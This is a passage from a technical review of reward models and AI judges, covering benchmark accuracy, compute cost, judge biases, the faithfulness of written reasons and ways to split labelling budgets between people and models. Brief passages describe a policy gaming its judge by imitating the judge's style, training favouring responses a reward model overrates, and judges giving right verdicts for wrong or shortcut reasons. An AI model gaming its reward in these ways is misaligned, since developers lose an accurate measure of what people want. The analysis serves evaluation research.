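Separate grades show which criterion a response failed, and a developer can change a criterion's weight without collecting new comparisons. But a rubric can't penalise a fault that nobody thought to list. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the scores of learned reward models and AI judges remain proxies for what the developer wants.

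Good criteria seem to help weaker judges. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the language model Gemma-2-27B picked the better response 59.1% of the time without criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself and 68.0% with criteria written by GPT-4o. That last figure is probably too high, because Liu, Wang and colleagues kept only the criteria that led GPT-4o to the right verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered criteria (75.9%, against 76.1% without any).

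### Accuracy against a standard reward model

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a standard reward model and a CLoud model from Gemma-2-27B, the model DeepSeek-GRM is built on, using compatible data. The table shows how often each model picked the better response. Frick and colleagues collected the human votes from Chatbot Arena, and their benchmark also supplies the checkable answers. RMB is a separate test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

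| Model | Human votes | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 68.3% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| CLoud (critique, then score) | 67.1% | 62.4% | 82.0% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one verdict | 64.7% | 59.8% | 86.0% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 verdicts | 65.3% | 60.4% | 88.5% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 verdicts, filtered | 67.2% | 63.2% | 90.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

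The standard reward model agreed with human votes more often than any version of DeepSeek-GRM did. DeepSeek-GRM's advantage on RMB came from the harmlessness pairs, where it got 76.1% right and the standard model got 51.0%, close to chance. On the helpfulness pairs, the standard model was ahead, 83.0% to 80.5%.

Even DeepSeek-GRM's higher average for a single verdict is uncertain. The paper gives the standard reward model's RewardBench score as 81.7% in one table, but the category scores in another table average 87.1%. Another baseline has the same two figures in reverse, so the two rows are probably swapped in one of the tables. If 87.1% is correct, the standard reward model's overall average is 70.0%, level with DeepSeek-GRM's single verdict.

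DeepSeek-GRM's weakness at judging checkable answers seems to come mostly from not having the right one. Its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when the team supplied the correct answer.

#### Results from 2026

Lambert writes that generative reward models "tend to be behind existing reward models" on benchmarks. In a newer test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B on 20,000 comparisons to either name the better response immediately or reason in writing first. It learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning. The table compares both methods with Skywork-Reward-V2, a standard reward model built on the same language model.

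| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Written reasoning first | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 83.2% |

Lambert's claim no longer holds as a general rule. The reasoning model has a slightly higher average, although the standard model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores higher on two of the three tests. Skywork-Reward-V2 also learned from about 20 million preference annotations, a thousand times as many as the reasoning model.

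The reasoning model's lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, the test of correctness against style described earlier. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that generative models as a group do better than standard ones on RM-Bench's hard cases and worse on its easy ones. Because JudgeBench also tests objective correctness, these results are good evidence that written reasoning helps a judge find mistakes, but they don't show whether it helps predict preferences about tone or length.

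More reasoning doesn't always help. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and is much larger than DeepSeek-GRM, on 300 RewardBench questions. It scored 95.6% on reasoning questions but only 73.3% on safety questions. Its overall score of 84.9% was slightly below DeepSeek-GRM's score on the full test.

### Averaging several verdicts

A language model can judge the same responses repeatedly and write something different each time. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the grades from all its attempts, which also reduces ties because 32 grades from 1 to 10 can total anything from 32 to 320. Repetition doesn't help a standard reward model because it returns the same number every time.

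With random sampling, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% across the four benchmarks with one verdict, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Part of this gain only makes up for accuracy lost to random sampling. When the model always wrote the most likely next token, a single verdict averaged 69.9%, just 1.1 points below the result with 32.

Taking the majority of eight verdicts helps only a little because the verdicts share most of their errors. One sampled verdict matched the human vote 62.4% of the time, and a majority of eight matched it 64.9% of the time. If errors were independent and every pair equally hard, the majority would have matched it about 76% of the time. Some human votes are also unpredictable, however many verdicts are sampled.

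Filtering worked better than adding more samples. The team trained a second model to predict whether each assessment led to the right verdict, and counted only the verdicts from the half it rated highest. Eight verdicts filtered this way averaged 72.0%, higher than the average for 32 unfiltered ones. The filter was a standard reward model, which returned one number for each written assessment.

### The computing behind each verdict

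A standard reward model processes all the tokens of a response together, but a generative one writes its assessment one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the network. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, an immediate verdict took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds, about 230 times as long. At those speeds, a million verdicts given one after another would take 33 hours without reasoning and 313 days with it.

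Processing many verdicts at once makes much better use of a GPU and narrows this gap. Reading a token and writing one take roughly the same amount of arithmetic, so a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000 does about three times as much arithmetic as a model of the same size that only reads. With 32 sampled assessments of that length, it does about 65 times as much.

Whether written assessments are practical during training depends largely on how much the policy writes. A 500-token assessment is about ten times as long as a 48-token summary. For a 3,000-token report, the same assessment adds only about a sixth to the compute used to generate text, if the judge and the policy are the same size.

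A judge that only compares pairs has to run more often than one that grades each response separately. GRPO needs a score for every response in a group. For a group of eight, separate grading takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

Research teams already train with written verdicts on a modest scale. He, Qu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on grades from a 72-billion-parameter judge, which could write up to 256 tokens per verdict. But Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-GRM's slow verdicts are an obstacle to using it in large reinforcement learning runs. Written verdicts are more practical for choosing between finished models or filtering a dataset, because they don't hold up a policy's training.

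#### Reasoning only when unsure

A judge can save computation by reasoning only about difficult pairs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' model first gives the probability that each response is better. It then writes out its reasoning only if the two probabilities are close and it also assigns noticeable probability to irrelevant tokens. *CAMEL* (2026) proposes a similar scheme.

This kept the average accuracy at 84.3% and cut the time per verdict from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. The saving was modest because the model still used reasoning on 61% of the pairs. It also missed some mistakes that the model made confidently, but few that reasoning would have corrected (64 out of 1,523).

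### Biases in the verdicts

#### Order

A judge's choice between two responses can depend on which comes first, as PaLM 2 Large's did for 18% of pairs in the labelling experiment described earlier. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to ignore order, but that may not be enough to prevent this.

Grading each response separately avoids the problem. He, Qu and colleagues compared this method with having the judge choose between two responses directly. They used ten language models on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured each method's agreement with human labels. With separate grading, the response with the higher grade won. For direct choices, the team averaged the agreement over both orders of the responses.

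Grades matched the human labels more often than direct choices did in all 28 comparisons with results. On summaries, Llama 3.1 405B's grades matched 79.3% of the time and its direct choices 72.8%. Across all ten models, the gap averaged just under 5 percentage points on summaries and helpfulness. It was often much larger on harmlessness, because some models' direct choices were little better than chance.

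Order effects alone could explain a gap of about 5 points. If a share $b$ of choices depends only on position, those choices match people half of the time when averaged over both orders. If the rest match with probability $q$, overall agreement is

$$\frac{b}{2} + (1-b)\,q$$

With $b = 0.18$ and $q = 0.78$, this gives 73%, 5 points less than a judge with no order effect.

The advantage of grades also depends on how a test treats ties. GPT-4.1 lost many points to ties on *Long-form RewardBench*. Leaving out tied pairs would make grading look better, since they are probably the hardest. All ten judges in He, Qu and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be less sensitive to order.

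#### Familiar text and superficial cues

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own writing. The risk is greater when related models write and judge the responses, because a policy could earn higher scores by imitating the judge's style. He, Qu and colleagues trained Qwen policies with Qwen judges but used OpenAI models to judge the final results. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how large the bias was. That would require human verdicts on the same pairs, to check whether the judge chooses text like its own more often than people do.

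A judge that writes out its reasons can still rely on superficial features. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted adverts of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response as the human expert, but it praised that response for its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading and never checked the length. The larger o3 found that the other response broke the limit and left out the game's name.

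### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

A judge choosing between two responses can easily be right by luck. Suppose it has a good reason for its choice on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares AI critiques with the reasons human annotators gave for the same pairs of responses. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model's. In mathematics, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom produces the right answer.

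For a finer measure, Wang and colleagues split each annotator's explanation into separate points, had 19 language models list five reasons for each verdict, and counted how many of the human points each model listed. The best models listed only about 40%. o3 and o3-mini picked the right response about equally often, but o3-mini listed almost 50% fewer of the human points.

Training can bring a judge's reasons closer to human ones. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the model's reasons matched those written by people. The trained model found 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% after training on verdicts alone. Its accuracy was also 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench. Human reasons therefore seem to contain useful information that verdicts lack, though annotators have to write them down.

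Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that seems too strong. A judge may give a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. It may also write a reason that people would recognise, even though it would have made the same choice without that reason.

None of these comparisons shows that the written reasons caused the verdict. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, reasoning corrected the immediate verdict on 11.2% of RewardBench pairs and turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on 6.7%. But the extra tokens also give the network more computation, which could explain some of these changes, and others may be random. A more direct test would be to edit the written reasons before the verdict, for example by reversing a claim about which advert was too long, and check whether the verdict changed.

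There are signs that the link between a judge's written reasons and its scores can be weak. When Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled several critiques from the CLoud model, the critiques varied a lot but the scores barely changed, so the scores seem to have depended mostly on the response rather than the critique. When the team told a model which response was better while collecting training examples, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its assessment, especially on reasoning tasks, and still gave the right grades.

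## How should a fixed budget be split between people and reward models?

A fixed budget can buy a few careful human verdicts or many cheap verdicts that are wrong more often. Which is better depends on whether the verdicts are for training a reward model or for measuring how good a policy is.

### One label per pair, or several?

A developer who can afford 30,000 human labels could label 30,000 pairs once, or label 10,000 pairs three times and take the majority vote. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per pair, even though the majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers more often than a single labeler did.

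A rough calculation suggests they were right. If a labeller matches the labellers' shared view with probability $p$, the information in one label is roughly proportional to

$$(2p-1)^2$$

This is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a label that is always right. The earlier estimates for Reddit summaries put $p$ at about 0.83 for one labeller and 0.92 for a majority of three, which gives 0.44 for a single label and 0.72 for a majority. Three single labels on different pairs total 1.32, almost twice as much for the same money. Repeated labels make more sense when new pairs are scarce, or when the developer needs to know how much people disagree.

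One label per example also works better for some kinds of testing. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, with a fixed budget of noisy labels, the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to label as many examples as possible once each. A reward model choosing between two responses is a classifier of this kind.

One label per pair is still the norm. The preference dataset MultiPref has four labels for every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one of the four, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

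*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) recommends spending more effort on each comparison when human labels are scarce. The labeller picks the best of $N$ responses, and that response becomes the preferred one in the comparison. The extra effort goes into finding a better response rather than checking the verdict, so this doesn't conflict with the advice above. When an AI judge supplies cheap labels, the paper recommends a smaller $N$ and more comparisons.

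The paper says a knockout tournament can find the best of $N$ responses in at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout among eight responses has three rounds and seven comparisons, so the method adds more work for labellers than the paper suggests.

### Good labels or cheap ones?

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tests the trade-off with good labels at $1 each and weak ones at $0.10. Averaged over five classification tasks, weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64. A mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and above that, good labels alone were best. A large budget buys enough good labels to train the model close to its limit, so adding weak ones doesn't help.

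These were not preference tasks, and the prices were arbitrary. At the prices given earlier, having a person compare two summaries costs over 100 times as much as using GPT-4o, not ten times, so weak labels probably remain worthwhile at much larger budgets.

Cheap labels can add little even in large numbers. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated ones improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 annotators did the human part of the curation, together labelling 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. If they kept up that pace, they labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, a tiny fraction of the millions in the dataset.

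### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers usually pair responses at random, so many comparisons have an obvious winner. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested alternatives in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden true scores, had noisy judges compare the items in pairs, and measured how closely each method's estimated scores correlated with the true ones.

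Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments in which players meet opponents with similar results. The first round is random. After that, the method favours pairs with a high value of

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. An even match scores 0.25 and a 90–10 match only 0.09, so close matches come first. The method stops when no informative pairs remain.

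Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 comparisons to do better, so Swiss InfoGain's choice of pairs saved about 86% of the comparisons. In a separate test, Swiss InfoGain seems to have used only about 550 comparisons, so the exact saving is unclear.

The saving may not carry over to reward models. The simulated items were each compared with many others, whereas a response in a typical reward-modelling dataset appears in one comparison. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos trained no reward models, and they present the method as a way to build a better dataset, not as a replacement for Bradley-Terry training. The method also needs labels in several rounds, because each round's pairs depend on earlier results, whereas random pairs can all be chosen in advance.

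There is also evidence against favouring close pairs. In Gooding and Mansoor's experiment, the pairs that labellers disagreed about most produced the least accurate reward model. A pair can look uncertain because the model hasn't yet learned to judge it, or because people are evenly split. The formula treats both cases the same, but a reward model probably learns more from the first kind of pair.

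### Sending some pairs to people and the rest to a model

If an AI judge labels most pairs correctly, a developer who pays people to label every pair spends most of the budget on pairs the judge would have got right. Three methods are designed to use human labels more selectively.

#### Predicting the best mix

Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method from the research institute Ai2 that predicts which pairs are worth a person's time:

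1. The team collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs, which became MultiPref.
2. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and recorded each model's score on RewardBench.
3. They fitted a regression that predicts this score from the kinds of pair that people labelled, such as how many had long prompts or very similar responses.
4. They used the regression to predict the scores of many other mixtures, without training on them, and chose the best.

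A mix of human and AI labels, about 37% of them human, beat the fully human version of MultiPref on RewardBench, and results on other preference datasets were similar. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI judge.

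The 37% leaves out the cost of building the predictor, which required human labels on every pair in MultiPref. A developer saves money only by reusing the predictor on new data. RewardBench is also a doubtful target, because in Frick and colleagues' test with human votes, higher scores on it tended to go with worse policies.

#### Finding labels that look wrong

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find an AI judge's mistakes. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. If most labels are right, the reward model learns the general pattern, and a wrong label will often go against that pattern.

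For each pair, the team subtracts the score of the response that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern and is probably right. A gap near zero or below it means that the reward model is unsure about, or disagrees with, a label it was trained on. The team sorts all the pairs by this gap and treats them differently along the resulting curve:

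- **Largest positive gaps.** They keep GPT-4o's label, after people check a very small sample to make sure that GPT-4o has understood the task.
- **Most negative gaps.** They reverse the label without asking anyone.
- **Low gaps just above those.** People label these pairs, starting from the most suspect.

A new reward model is then trained on the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and on the AI labels that look safe. The cycle repeats with the new model's scores. The team ran this cycle on a quarter of the dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the rest.

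The method used 6% of the human labels for a dialogue dataset and 7% of those for the Reddit summaries. Accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on dialogue, and from its 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. The team then trained policies on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their responses with those of the starting policy.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
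|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The random and suspect pairs received the same number of human labels, so the choice of pairs mattered. The method also needed to repeat the human labels and leave out doubtful AI ones. Without those two steps, accuracy on dialogue after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method, because the corrections were too few to outweigh the remaining mistakes.

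These results probably overstate how well the method would work with real labellers, because the "human" labels came from existing datasets and were then altered. The team trained a reward model on these labels and reversed every one that differed from the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The team then treated the altered labels as correct, which helps explain how accuracy on summaries could reach 88%, when even a perfect reward model would match at most about 83% of ordinary labels.

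The cleaning seems to have removed more errors than it added, since a policy trained on all the cleaned dialogue labels won 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. But real labellers make more mistakes on difficult pairs, which are the ones this method sends them.

#### Letting the reward model label its own data

Self-evolved reward learning, a method from Huang, Fan and colleagues, needs no AI judge. A reward model trains on 15% of the human labels, then estimates the probability that each remaining response is good. It keeps pairs in which one response is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, and trains on its own labels for them. In later rounds, it selects pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses seem good or both seem bad. Training stops when too few pairs qualify.

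Across four datasets and three base models, accuracy averaged 61.9% after training on the first 15% of human labels, 69.8% after self-labelling and 70.1% after training on all the human labels. With self-labelling, the largest base model, which has 13 billion parameters, fell about 1 point short of its accuracy with all the human labels, while the other two matched theirs on average. In one case, on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% whether it trained on 15% of the labels or all of them.

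The paper's proof that self-labelling won't reduce accuracy assumes that the model's confident verdicts are right more than half the time. That assumption seems too weak, because a reward model's mistakes follow patterns, and training on its own verdicts can reinforce those mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tried their method with no human labels, and accuracy stayed at about 75% for five rounds. This is compatible with Huang, Fan and colleagues' result, because their models started with few labels and could still make better use of them, while Xu and colleagues' reward model had already learned from a large set of GPT-4o's labels. Self-labelling can probably spread a pattern found in the first labels, but it can't add a new preference.

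### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old one's. A reward model can compare 100,000 pairs within a day, but the average of its verdicts will usually be wrong, even if it favours neither policy. If people prefer the new policy 70% of the time and the reward model is right 75% of the time whichever response is better, it will choose the new policy in

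$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 60\%$$

of pairs. Comparing more pairs only measures the wrong number more precisely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw average is unbiased for every possible true value only if the judge is perfect.

Such averages can be misleading when comparing translation systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), 95% confidence intervals calculated from an AI judge's verdicts alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

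A judge's errors can even reverse a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions where a judge's answers serve as the answer key and every tested model gets right everything the judge gets right. The models then differ only on questions the judge got wrong, where correct answers are marked wrong, so the best model ranks last.

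Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average with a small number of human verdicts. Let $f$ be 1 if the reward model prefers the new policy's response and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the same for a person. With $N$ machine verdicts and another $n$ pairs judged by both, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j)$$

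The first term is the reward model's average, and the second is its average error. For example, a reward model might pick the new policy in 60% of 100,000 pairs. If it picks the new policy in 59% of 400 other pairs and people pick it in 68% of them, the model's rate is 9 points too low, and the corrected estimate is $60 + 9 = 69\%$.

On average, this gives the right answer whatever mistakes the reward model makes, as long as the human-judged pairs are a random sample. Pairs that people labeled for training because they were suspect or closely matched aren't a random sample, so a developer has to set aside money for a separate one.

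#### How many human labels does this save?

The correction has its own sampling error, so it doesn't always help. A weight $\lambda$ on the machine verdicts, in both terms, solves this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - \lambda f_j)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the human verdicts count, and with $\lambda = 1$, this is the plain correction.

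Take the simplest case, in which people prefer each policy half of the time, the reward model has accuracy $a$ whichever response is better, and machine verdicts are unlimited. The correlation between human and machine verdicts is then $\rho = 2a - 1$. For the same precision, the number of human labels needed, as a share of the number needed without a reward model, is

$$1 - 2\lambda\rho + \lambda^2$$

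This is lowest when $\lambda = \rho$, where it equals $1 - \rho^2$, so the reward model saves a fraction $\rho^2$ of the human labels. The saving is 25% at 75% accuracy, where $\rho$ is 0.5, and 64% at 90% accuracy, where $\rho$ is 0.8.

The last column of the table shows how many human labels are needed for a margin of error of 3 points. Without a reward model, the number is 1,067.

| Reward model's accuracy | Saving, best weight | Saving, no weight | Labels for ±3 points, best weight |
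|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | None (60% more needed) | 1,024 |
| 70% | 16% | None (20% more needed) | 896 |
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 800 |
| 80% | 36% | 20% | 683 |
| 90% | 64% | 60% | 384 |

At 75% accuracy, the plain correction saves nothing. The difference $h - f$ is $+1$ or $-1$ on a quarter of the pairs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.25. The human verdict it replaces has the same variance when verdicts are evenly split.

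With $N$ machine verdicts and $n$ human ones, the reduction in variance is $N/(N+n)$ of what unlimited machine verdicts would give. Ten machine verdicts for every human one give 91% of that maximum. Measurement therefore doesn't require millions of machine verdicts, and a slow but accurate AI judge may be a better choice than a reward model.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the weighted correction on six translation datasets, using scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. It consistently gave narrower confidence intervals than human scores alone, and the intervals contained the true difference between two systems close to 95% of the time. The saving again depends on a squared correlation, this time between the difference in the two systems' human scores and the difference in their machine scores.

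They also found that it is better to compare two systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimates by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With very few human labels, the standard significance test could produce too many false positives, because the best weight also has to be estimated from those labels.

#### Limits on the saving

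Disagreement between people sets one limit. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the new policy's response in some pair. A single person's verdict on it has variance $q(1-q)$, which no model can predict from the text, and two people disagree about it with probability $2q(1-q)$. If two labellers agree on a share $A$ of all pairs, the unpredictable variance therefore averages $(1-A)/2$. The total variance is $1/4$ when verdicts are balanced, so the largest possible saving is

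$$1 - \frac{(1-A)/2}{1/4} = 2A - 1$$

At 72% agreement, a developer with a perfect model of human preferences would still have to pay for 56% of the labels.

A different limit applies to tasks on which the tested model usually succeeds. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

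The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, randomly sampled examples and every unbiased method that doesn't model how the verdicts depend on the prompt. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with graded verdicts. The limit is looser for better judges. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, it could save up to three quarters of the labels.

A judge with a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer is right 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are correct. Another judge might reject every wrong answer but also reject some correct ones, which make up 10% of all answers. Its agreement rate is also 90%, but it reduces the number of labels needed by 44%.

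In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, judges usually saved less than half of the labels. When GPT-4 was compared with expert judges, it saved less than half for all six chatbots. Savings were often much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model it is testing.

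The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. It also doesn't apply to the evenly matched policies in the table, because any useful judge agrees with people more than 50% of the time. For those policies, halving the number of human labels would require a reward model with about 85% accuracy, which is higher than most reward models achieve on human preferences.

The savings may also be smaller for a policy trained against the same reward model, since training favours responses that the reward model overrates. The correction still works, but it needs new human verdicts on that policy's responses. Using a judge that was not used in the training will probably reduce the number of verdicts needed.

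Buying more training labels does little to make measurement cheaper. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of comparisons raises a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. An increase in accuracy from 75% to 76.1% would cut the human labels needed for a 3-point margin from 800 to 776. If the doubling took another 64,832 comparisons, it would save that many labels only after about 2,700 such measurements.
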